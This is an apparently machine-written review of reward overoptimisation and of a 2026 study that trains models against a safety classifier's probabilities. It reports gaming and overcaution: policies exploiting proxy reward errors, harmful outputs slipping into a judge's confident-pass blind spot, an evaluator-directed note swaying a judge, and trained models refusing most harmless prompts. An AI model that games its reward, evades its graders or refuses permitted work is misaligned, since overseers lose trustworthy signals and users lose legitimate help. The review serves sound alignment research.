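Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimise. A KL divergence of 10 can therefore be far past the gold-score peak for best-of-n but short of it for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

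### What moved the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and later. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

The size of the steered model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from steering than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

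Surprisingly, the KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and later work with ensembles found a small penalty useful.

### Why the score falls

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 above average on the proxy will then average 1 above average on the gold score. Noise accounts for the other half of the gain, but responses with higher proxy scores still have higher gold scores on average.

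The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the text moves away from its training data. Gao and colleagues give an example they had seen in other experiments. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and steering then produces answers that are much too long.

For some kinds of error, the usual argument for a KL penalty fails completely. That argument is that the penalty keeps the steered model close to the base model, where the proxy is reliable.

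### Rare texts with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true value of a text plus an error. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) The results depend on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. A normal distribution has a light tail.

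If the proxy's scores have a heavy tail under the base model, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some steered model reaches the target within the budget. The proof builds one. Pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t. Those texts score at least t, so they add about c or more to the average. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(score > t)]

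The next table works this out for c = 10 and two possible tails.

| Threshold t | Share of texts above t after steering | KL divergence, heavy tail 1/t³ | KL divergence, exponential tail e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average proxy score rises by about 15 with the heavy tail and 10 with the exponential one. With the heavy tail, the steered model's divergence from the base model goes to zero as the threshold rises, because the steered model almost never writes anything unusual. In the last row, it writes a vastly overrated text once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behaves like the base model, so users get practically no improvement despite the much higher proxy score.

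The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, in which case real gains are still possible.

Stronger steering keeps raising the average true value if the true value and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. The average then grows without limit as the penalty weight λ approaches zero.

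The independence assumption is weak because real graders make different errors on different kinds of text. Even if the errors average zero at every level of quality, selecting for higher scores can fail to keep improving quality. In one counterexample, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the grader is noisy for texts with quality between −1 and 1 but exact for all others. The highest scores then go to mediocre texts with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of the top-scoring texts tends to 0. By my arithmetic it would tend to 1, but in either case it stops improving.

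### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

Random samples provide little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that training the model to write it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The catastrophe in the theorem requires sequences that score far higher and are far more probable. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove,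 that the errors are also light-tailed.

If these tails are light, something else must explain why the gold score fell in the 2022 experiment. Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors were not independent of quality, because features that earn undeserved reward may also make a text worse. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), however, found heavy tails once an attack steered a model toward token sequences that exploit the reward model. So a reward model can look safe on ordinary text but have a heavy tail on the text that steering produces. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose sharply and then collapsed. It was much steadier under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to texts whose probability has multiplied many times over. In the second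 row of the table above, the heavy-tailed trick has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a Rényi divergence (of order 2) of about 11.5.

Keeping the reward within a fixed range also rules out the catastrophe. If R lies between 0 and 1, as with Perspective's score or OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety, the average reward can't rise by more than √(KL/2), which is 0.1 for a KL divergence of 0.02. Ordinary overoptimisation can still happen, as it did with the garbled response in the three-response example, where all the scores lay between 0 and 1.

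### Which findings held up

The rise and fall has appeared in many other settings. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with a different family of models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fit those results well, but a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fit about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

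Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The peak gain in gold score grew as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

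They also prove a ceiling for a simplified model in which gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL budget and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of that many normal draws lies about √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds ln(2pM), more steering can't raise the ceiling. The formula suggests that ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which for best-of-n means ten times as many draws. It doesn't give a safe budget, because nobody knows p for a real system.

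This theory explains why the gold score stops rising but not why it then falls. In the experiments, √(ln M) also fit the results barely better than ln M with the smallest proxy (0.992 against 0.990, where 1 is perfect). When the labels were noisy, it fit slightly worse than ln M.

A proxy's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it works as a reward. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories, with a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold model. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that only named a winner, but the latter trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. With an untrained version of the same judge, the writer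 was rated 542 at that point, even though that judge was much less accurate on the fixed test.

This weakens the advice from Xie and colleagues to check a reward's correlation with human ratings before training, though the check can still expose a bad reward. The comparison may be biased, however. The gold judge and the judges that did better learned by the same method to name a winner without reasoning, so those judges may share some of the gold judge's errors.

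Moderate steering with a good current reward model can still work well. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested best-of-64 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using attacks that write the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time, down from 54.0% without steering. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 6.0% to 0.4%, and the helpfulness score rose from 8.03 to 8.67. A method that changed the scores of individual tokens also made the model safer, but the text was often incoherent and the helpfulness score fell to 7.34. The KL divergence of best-of-64 is only about 3.2, so these results don't contradict the failures under stronger steering.

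### When a safety filter comes first

Many systems discard responses that a safety model flags and then return the remaining response with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how this can make a rare filtering error common.

Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than any safe response. The system returns an unsafe response whenever at least one of the n draws is of this kind, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 15% for n = 16, 63% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 500. The probability rises because the ranking step selects the responses the filter wrongly passes, even though the filter's error rate stays the same.

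Unsafe responses beat every safe one in this extreme example, but the same problem arises whenever their rewards have a heavier tail than those of the safe responses that pass. The chance of returning an unsafe response then approaches 100% as n grows, even if the average errors of both the filter and the reward are tiny. A reward for helpfulness could plausibly cause this, since a complete answer to a dangerous question may look more helpful than a cautious one. In experiments with language models, Wachi and colleagues found that unsafe responses outranked all the safe ones more often as n increased, and that this drove the rise in unsafe output.

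Staying close to the filtered base model limits the damage. If a share κ of the filtered output is unsafe, steering can change that share by at most

√((C − 1) · κ(1 − κ))

where C is the average factor by which steering has multiplied the probability of the texts it produces. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the unsafe share can rise to at most about 11%. With C = 1, meaning no steering, it stays at 1%. No amount of closeness removes that 1%, and Wachi and colleagues warn that a cautious selection rule isn't always safer than plain best-of-n.

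### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop early. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) estimate the best n from a sample of responses that have both proxy and gold scores. They also test a softer form of best-of-n, which picks among the n responses with probabilities proportional to exp(R/λ). In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of responses, well-tuned soft selection gave a true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50.

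Their method relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as n increases, but the theorem as stated is too broad. If good texts occur in two bands of the proxy's ranking, one near the middle and one near the top, the true reward can peak, fall and peak again. The theorem holds when quality rises and falls at most once as the proxy score increases, which may be common in practice.

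Soft selection is also hard to tune when a system has several kinds of error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions by their predicted safety and task scores. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations, and the overall benefit was modest.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared using the average score, using the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty prevented any visible overoptimisation up to 12,500 draws. Averaging failed to prevent it when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, preventing it also required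 a small KL penalty. An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, and shared errors are likely when the models learn from the same labels.

Pessimistic methods lower the reward for responses that the reward model can't score reliably. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a model trained on such a reward needed no KL penalty and moved far from the base model without losing quality, while one trained on the ordinary proxy reward did much worse without the penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea to best-of-n and reports steady improvement as n grows, whereas ordinary best-of-n improves and then gets worse. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead guides training toward regions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, because the reward model tends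 to be more accurate there, and this also worked better than a KL penalty. These results suggest that what matters is whether the reward is still accurate, and that distance from the base model is a crude measure of this.

Developers can also collect new labels on the steered model's output and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd · ln k to the gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

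### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model is itself a grader. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 responses described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" that lets water in. The gold model gave this response 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the pothole was the better answer by the experiment's definition.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold labels but not the gap between those labels and what people want. The second gap may also widen under steering, and the gold score would not reveal it. If the gold model and the proxy both give high scores to confident falsehoods, training can make these falsehoods much more common while both scores rise.

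Using related models makes such shared errors more likely. The 2022 experiment used GPT-3 models throughout, and Raychev and colleagues used the Qwen3 family for the gold judge, the proxies and the writers. Their gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but its accuracy on stories written to score highly with another model is unknown. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

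The gap between the gold score and the real goal is even wider for safety, because a gold model scores the text and not the injury that may follow from it. The experiments give good evidence that an imperfect reward can fail when it is optimized too hard, and they help compare remedies, but they can't establish how much steering is safe for people. Adding a second judge that makes different mistakes can reveal some of the errors the first one misses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses two reference judges to look for harm that a safety classifier misses during training.

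## A safety classifier's probability as the reward: a 2026 validation study

A guard model's probability that a response is harmful can become a reward in the same way as Perspective API's toxicity score:

r = 1 − p(harm)

Using a safety classifier's probability as the reward removes the need to collect comparisons or train a reward model first. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, published in November 2026, researchers at the Korean telecom company KT and two universities scored 76,800 responses in each training run. The classifier cost about two dollars per run, whereas Safe RLHF needed some 70 human raters.

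Using a safety classifier's probability as the reward takes little compute, but the reward still has errors, and the gold-reward experiments showed that strong steering can exploit them. The KT study therefore tests what a team should check before and during training.

### What a guard's verdict teaches by itself

Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the simplest version. A small model, Qwen3-4B, trained only on harmful prompts and received a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard classified both its reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. After training, a different guard, WildGuard, classified 100% of the model's responses as safe, up from 64.7%, but the model refused 96.6% of the test prompts.

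The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The model refused 96.6% of all the prompts, so even if it refused every harmful one, it must also have refused at least 135 of the harmless ones, or 64%.

To remedy this, Alibaba used a helpfulness score as the reward, capped at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard rated 98.1% of the responses safe. A larger Qwen model, used as a second judge, rated 86.5% safe.

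### A judge that returns only probabilities

The KT researchers used Jev, a commercial judge from the company TypeSafe. Jev takes a question with fixed answers and returns a probability for each, rounded to two decimal places. It does not write text. Its exact architecture is unknown, according to *JEV versus LLMs* (2026).

For harmful prompts, the classifier estimated the probability that the response "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society". For all other prompts, it estimated the probability that the response was a refusal, and the reward was 1 − p(refusal), so the model could not get the maximum reward by refusing everything.

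Jev's main attraction is its calibration. On WildGuardTest, a set of human-labeled responses, its average calibration error was 1.4%, compared with 4.9% for Llama Guard 3 and 5.6% for WildGuard. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found a similar error of 1.9% when Jev chose between pairs of answers.

This calibration, like Perspective API's, may not carry over to other texts. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), Jev estimated how likely it was that documents supported a claim, with a calibration error of 9.9%. Of the claims it gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported. Better calibration also doesn't guarantee closer agreement with people. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Jev was better calibrated than two rival judges, but its helpfulness scores correlated less with human ratings (0.41, against 0.45 and 0.49).

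### The confidence gate and four checks

Teams often save money by accepting a cheap judge's confident verdicts and sending the rest to a stronger model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this arrangement with Jev. For a yes-or-no question, confidence is the larger of the probabilities of yes and no. The KT researchers set the threshold at 0.93, so the judge passes a response if its probability of harm is below 0.07 and flags it if the probability is 0.93 or above. Responses in between are uncertain and can go to the stronger model.

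A harmful response with p = 0.03 passes this gate, so the second judge never reads it, and it earns a reward of 0.97. The researchers call this a confident miss. Their main worry was that training would move harmful text into this blind spot, which they call gate escape. Their protocol has four stages:

1. Before training, fix the wording of the questions and choose the lowest threshold at which confident verdicts are at least 95% accurate on 100 labeled responses.
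2. Run the judge on a larger set of human-labeled responses to see which way its errors go and whether other judges share them.
3. Train the model, and track how much harmful text the judge confidently passes.
4. Have people label a sample of responses from late in training.

The researchers fixed only the threshold rule in advance. They drew the other criteria from their results, so the study illustrates the protocol but does not test it independently.

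The protocol also covers version changes, which caused a lot of trouble with Perspective API. When TypeSafe updated Jev, the researchers rescored 4,324 responses for 14 cents, and the two versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of them, depending on the dataset. Reapplying the threshold rule would have lowered the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two responses, so they kept the old value. A calibration set of 100 is evidently small for setting a threshold.

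### Errors before any training

Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses in WildGuardTest (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. This makes needless refusals less likely, but training can exploit the one kind of confident error Jev made, which was passing harmful responses.

The other guards missed many of the same responses as Jev. With the gate set to send the same share of responses to a second judge, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 10.9% of the harmful responses and WildGuard 12.4%. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev missed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard 16. If the errors were independent, each would have missed only three or four of those 30, so adding a second guard provides much less protection than you would expect from their separate error rates.

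Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced the confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but 63% of all responses then needed a second judge, which removes most of the savings.

The researchers also added sentences to harmful responses, such as claims that the text was safe. At most 1.7% of the verdicts changed, and none of the confident ones did. Jev was less steady in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, where a note addressed to the evaluator succeeded in 23.3% of attempts when Jev chose between two answers and in 4.9% with a checklist. Robustness on one type of question is therefore weak evidence of robustness on another.

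### The share and the amount of passed harm

The study trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model generates several responses to each prompt (eight in this study), and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each run had 300 steps of 32 prompts, and 40% of the prompts in the training pool were harmful.

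In the main runs λ was only 0.001, and the median KL divergence per token at the end of training was 0.27 to 0.40, or very roughly 50 to 80 for a 200-token answer. In the gold-reward experiments, best-of-60,000 sampling reached a KL divergence of only about 10.

Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, measured harm during training but did not affect the reward. The next table shows results per 10,000 responses to harmful prompts in the main Llama run, based on Qwen3Guard's labels.

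| Responses | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,030 | 300 |
| Harmful and confidently passed by Jev | 148 | 54 |
| Harmful and flagged or uncertain | 882 | 246 |
| Passed share of the harmful responses | 14% | 18% |

The number of passed harmful responses fell by 64%. Their share rose only because the harm that Jev detected fell slightly faster, by 72%. The researchers call this concentration and reserve "escape" for a rise in the number of passed harmful responses.

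The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, according to Qwen3Guard's labels, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. The protocol required a human audit of the other four, but only two were audited. With gpt-oss as the reference, the amount fell in 10 of the 11 runs.

The choice of reference mattered more when WildGuard supplied the reward. Passed harm did not change significantly by Qwen3Guard's labels, but by gpt-oss's labels it rose in both runs. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of the 310 late responses behind that rise unsafe.

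### Safety, helpfulness and refusals after training

The study used 300 of the harmful requests in HarmBench, whose official classifier labels whether the model complied. Each cell below gives the results of two runs that differ only in their random seed.

| Model and reward | Harmful compliance, HarmBench | Win rate against original model | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
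| Llama, original | 0.287 | – | 0.080 | 0.287 |
| Llama, probability | 0.040 / 0.153 | 0.227 / 0.341 | 0.060 / 0.072 | 0.256 / 0.157 |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 0.017 / 0.033 | 0.594 / 0.532 | 0.068 / 0.080 | 0.428 / 0.229 |
| Llama, rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.163 / 0.167 | 0.275 / 0.339 | 0.048 / 0.028 | 0.090 / 0.240 |
| Qwen, original | 0.240 | – | 0.084 | 0.179 |
| Qwen, probability | 0.053 / 0.047 | 0.168 / 0.197 | 0.100 / 0.208 | 0.478 / 0.769 |
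| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 0.027 / 0.117 | 0.441 / 0.465 | 0.244 / 0.104 | 0.702 / 0.266 |

The probability reward made both models much safer but less useful. On ordinary instructions, gpt-oss picked the original Llama model's answer over the trained model's in most comparisons. The trained model's answers averaged 183 tokens in one run and 283 in the other, compared with 444 for the original. The reward on harmless prompts penalized only refusal, so a curt answer scored as well as a thorough one.

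The helpfulness term changes that reward to h/4 − p(refusal), where h is Jev's rating of the answer from 0 to 4. With this term, Llama beat its original version, and its harmful compliance fell from 0.287 to 0.033 or less. Qwen recovered most of its helpfulness but still lost slightly more comparisons than it won. No person checked gpt-oss's preferences.

The study measured over-refusal with XSTest's 250 safe prompts and OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 prompts intended to provoke needless refusals. In one Llama run with the helpfulness term, refusals fell slightly on XSTest but rose from 28.7% to 42.8% on OR-Bench-Hard. Judged by XSTest alone, the run would have appeared to improve safety without adding needless refusals.

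Qwen trained on the probability alone refused 47.8% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts in one run and 76.9% in the other, even though training had penalized refusals on borderline prompts. Two seeds are too few to tell which result is typical. Within the second Llama run with the probability reward, the harmful compliance rate rose from 0.013 at step 200 to 0.153 at step 300, so the stopping point mattered more than some differences between rewards. Both models are small by current standards, and the training changed only small added sets of weights, so larger models may behave differently.

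### Why rounding made the reward worse

One set of Llama runs kept Jev as the judge but rounded the reward to 1 if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.

| p(harm) | Probability reward | Rounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |

With rounding, the model has no reason to prefer the first response to the third. It also learns nothing from a group of eight responses that all score 1 or all score 0, because none of them beats the average. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability that a group of G responses is mixed:

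P(mixed) = 1 − s^G − (1 − s)^G

Here s is the probability that one response to the prompt is safe. For groups of eight, P(mixed) is 99% when s = 0.5, 57% when s = 0.9 and 8% when s = 0.99. It is also 8% when s = 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing from the prompts it handles worst. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, half of the groups contained only unsafe responses.

In the KT study, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts gave Llama no signal with the rounded reward, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability. That is still a lot, probably because Jev rounds to two decimals, so eight clear refusals can all score 0.00.

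The researchers also say that rounding makes the remaining signals too large, since the rounded rewards within a mixed group had a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.06 for the unrounded probability. This explanation is less convincing because their version of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels most of that difference.

Harmful responses that the classifier confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two rounded runs, to nearly 4% of responses to harmful prompts. The study defines this as escape. Harmful compliance on HarmBench had fallen to about 0.165, so a team that looked only at that benchmark would have approved the reward. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the rise was significant only for health-related prompts, but the researchers made that comparison after seeing the results, and labels from gpt-oss did not confirm it.

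The evidence against rounding comes from two runs of one model, and the study did not test rewards with three or five levels. Yes-or-no verdicts from another judge, gpt-4o-mini, were also associated with more passed harm on Llama but less on Qwen, and none of those changes was significant.

Chen and colleagues keep the yes-or-no verdict and supply the missing signal by also training the model to reproduce a safe example answer to each harmful prompt. With Qwen3-4B, this cut harmful compliance on HarmBench from 38.2% to 3.2%, while plain GRPO cut it only to 32.6%. XSTest refusals stayed at about 1%. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, use the guard as a filter instead of a reward. They instruct the model to refuse harmful prompts, discard the responses the guard classifies as unsafe, and fine-tune the model on the rest. For a very small model, this was safer than GRPO and took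 about a seventh of the time, though the model still complied with 40% of HarmBench requests. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, argue that a single coarse safety score invites reward hacking, so they add up four scores, for recognizing the danger, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning and answer consistent, and offering useful advice.

### Grader error or an unclear boundary?

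For the human audit, two annotators labeled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. These included 60 disputed passes, which Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labeled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for eight of the 60 (13.3%, 95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%), so Qwen3Guard's labels overstated the amount of passed harm by a factor of seven or more. When both judges labeled a response safe, the annotators almost always did too.

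The annotators agreed on about 85% of the responses that both could judge, but their kappa was only 0.21 because most responses were harmless and chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement. Much of their disagreement was about the disputed passes. Twenty of those 60 responses got a harmful label from at least one annotator, but no confident miss got one from both.

The 13.3% depends partly on whose label settled the disagreements. The study used one designated annotator's label. If it had used the other annotator's, at least 12 of the 60 (20%) would have counted as harmful.

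The researchers suggest that the shared blind spot lies on a boundary that people also find unclear. The split labels and the behavior of stronger judges support this. Across the whole audit, ten confident passes had a final label of harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged only one of them, and gpt-4o-mini flagged none. If the boundary is unclear, the passes these judges didn't flag are not necessarily mistakes.

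Shared error would look much the same, however, since guards and language models may learn from similar data and so have the same gaps. Two annotators can't distinguish between these explanations, but a larger panel with relevant expertise could. Its members would keep disagreeing about a borderline response but would mostly agree about one whose danger takes expert knowledge to recognize.

Sending uncertain responses to a second judge doesn't correct either kind of confident miss, and the second judge makes errors of its own. Among the uncertain responses in the audit, gpt-4o-mini flagged seven of the nine harmful ones but also 58% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged eight of the harmful ones and 26% of the harmless ones. When gpt-4o-mini's verdicts on uncertain responses were part of Llama's reward, the trained model refused 39% to 50% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, with no clear gain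 in safety.

### How far a verdict depends on the judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, used one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and changed only its instructions, writing 12 versions that all defined harm the same way. The judge read six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests. It called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the version. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure accounted for most of the variation.

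Copyright requests caused most of that range, so it is less alarming than it looks. The harmful share varied by 39.6 points on copyright requests and by no more than 5.4 points in any other category, including 4.3 points on chemical and biological requests. The least safe and the safest models also kept their ranks, though some in the middle swapped. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording is best.

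*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with more than 6,600 human labels for responses to requests that include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Several widely used judges did little better than chance, and agreement among them did not reliably mean they were right. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only responses that another judge had flagged. Still, one of the weak judges was HarmBench's official classifier, which produced the KT study's main safety result. The KT study used no jailbreaks in that test, so its figures are probably more reliable than this comparison suggests.

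*ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between safety judges and advises against treating any single judge's rate as the truth. In the KT study, the kappa between the two reference judges was 0.56 to 0.62.

### Safety scores that ignore capability

A safety judge can also label incompetent answers as harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on ordinary tasks and then gave them harmful prompts. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often answered those prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 labeled many of these answers unsafe, even though a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime, and the model's harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

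The conclusions also depended on the test. A Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics looked safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. During training, the smallest model gave harmful responses less often but also refused less often, so it looked safer by one measure and less safe by the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score, which would expose the single letters but not a model that fluently refuses everything.

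The KT study measured helpfulness and refusals but not reasoning or knowledge. Chen and colleagues did test reasoning. With plain GRPO and a yes-or-no safety reward, the average score on four mathematics and science tests rose from 74.5% to 75.7% for Qwen3-4B but fell from 67.7% to 63.3% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts rose from 0.4% to 25.6%.
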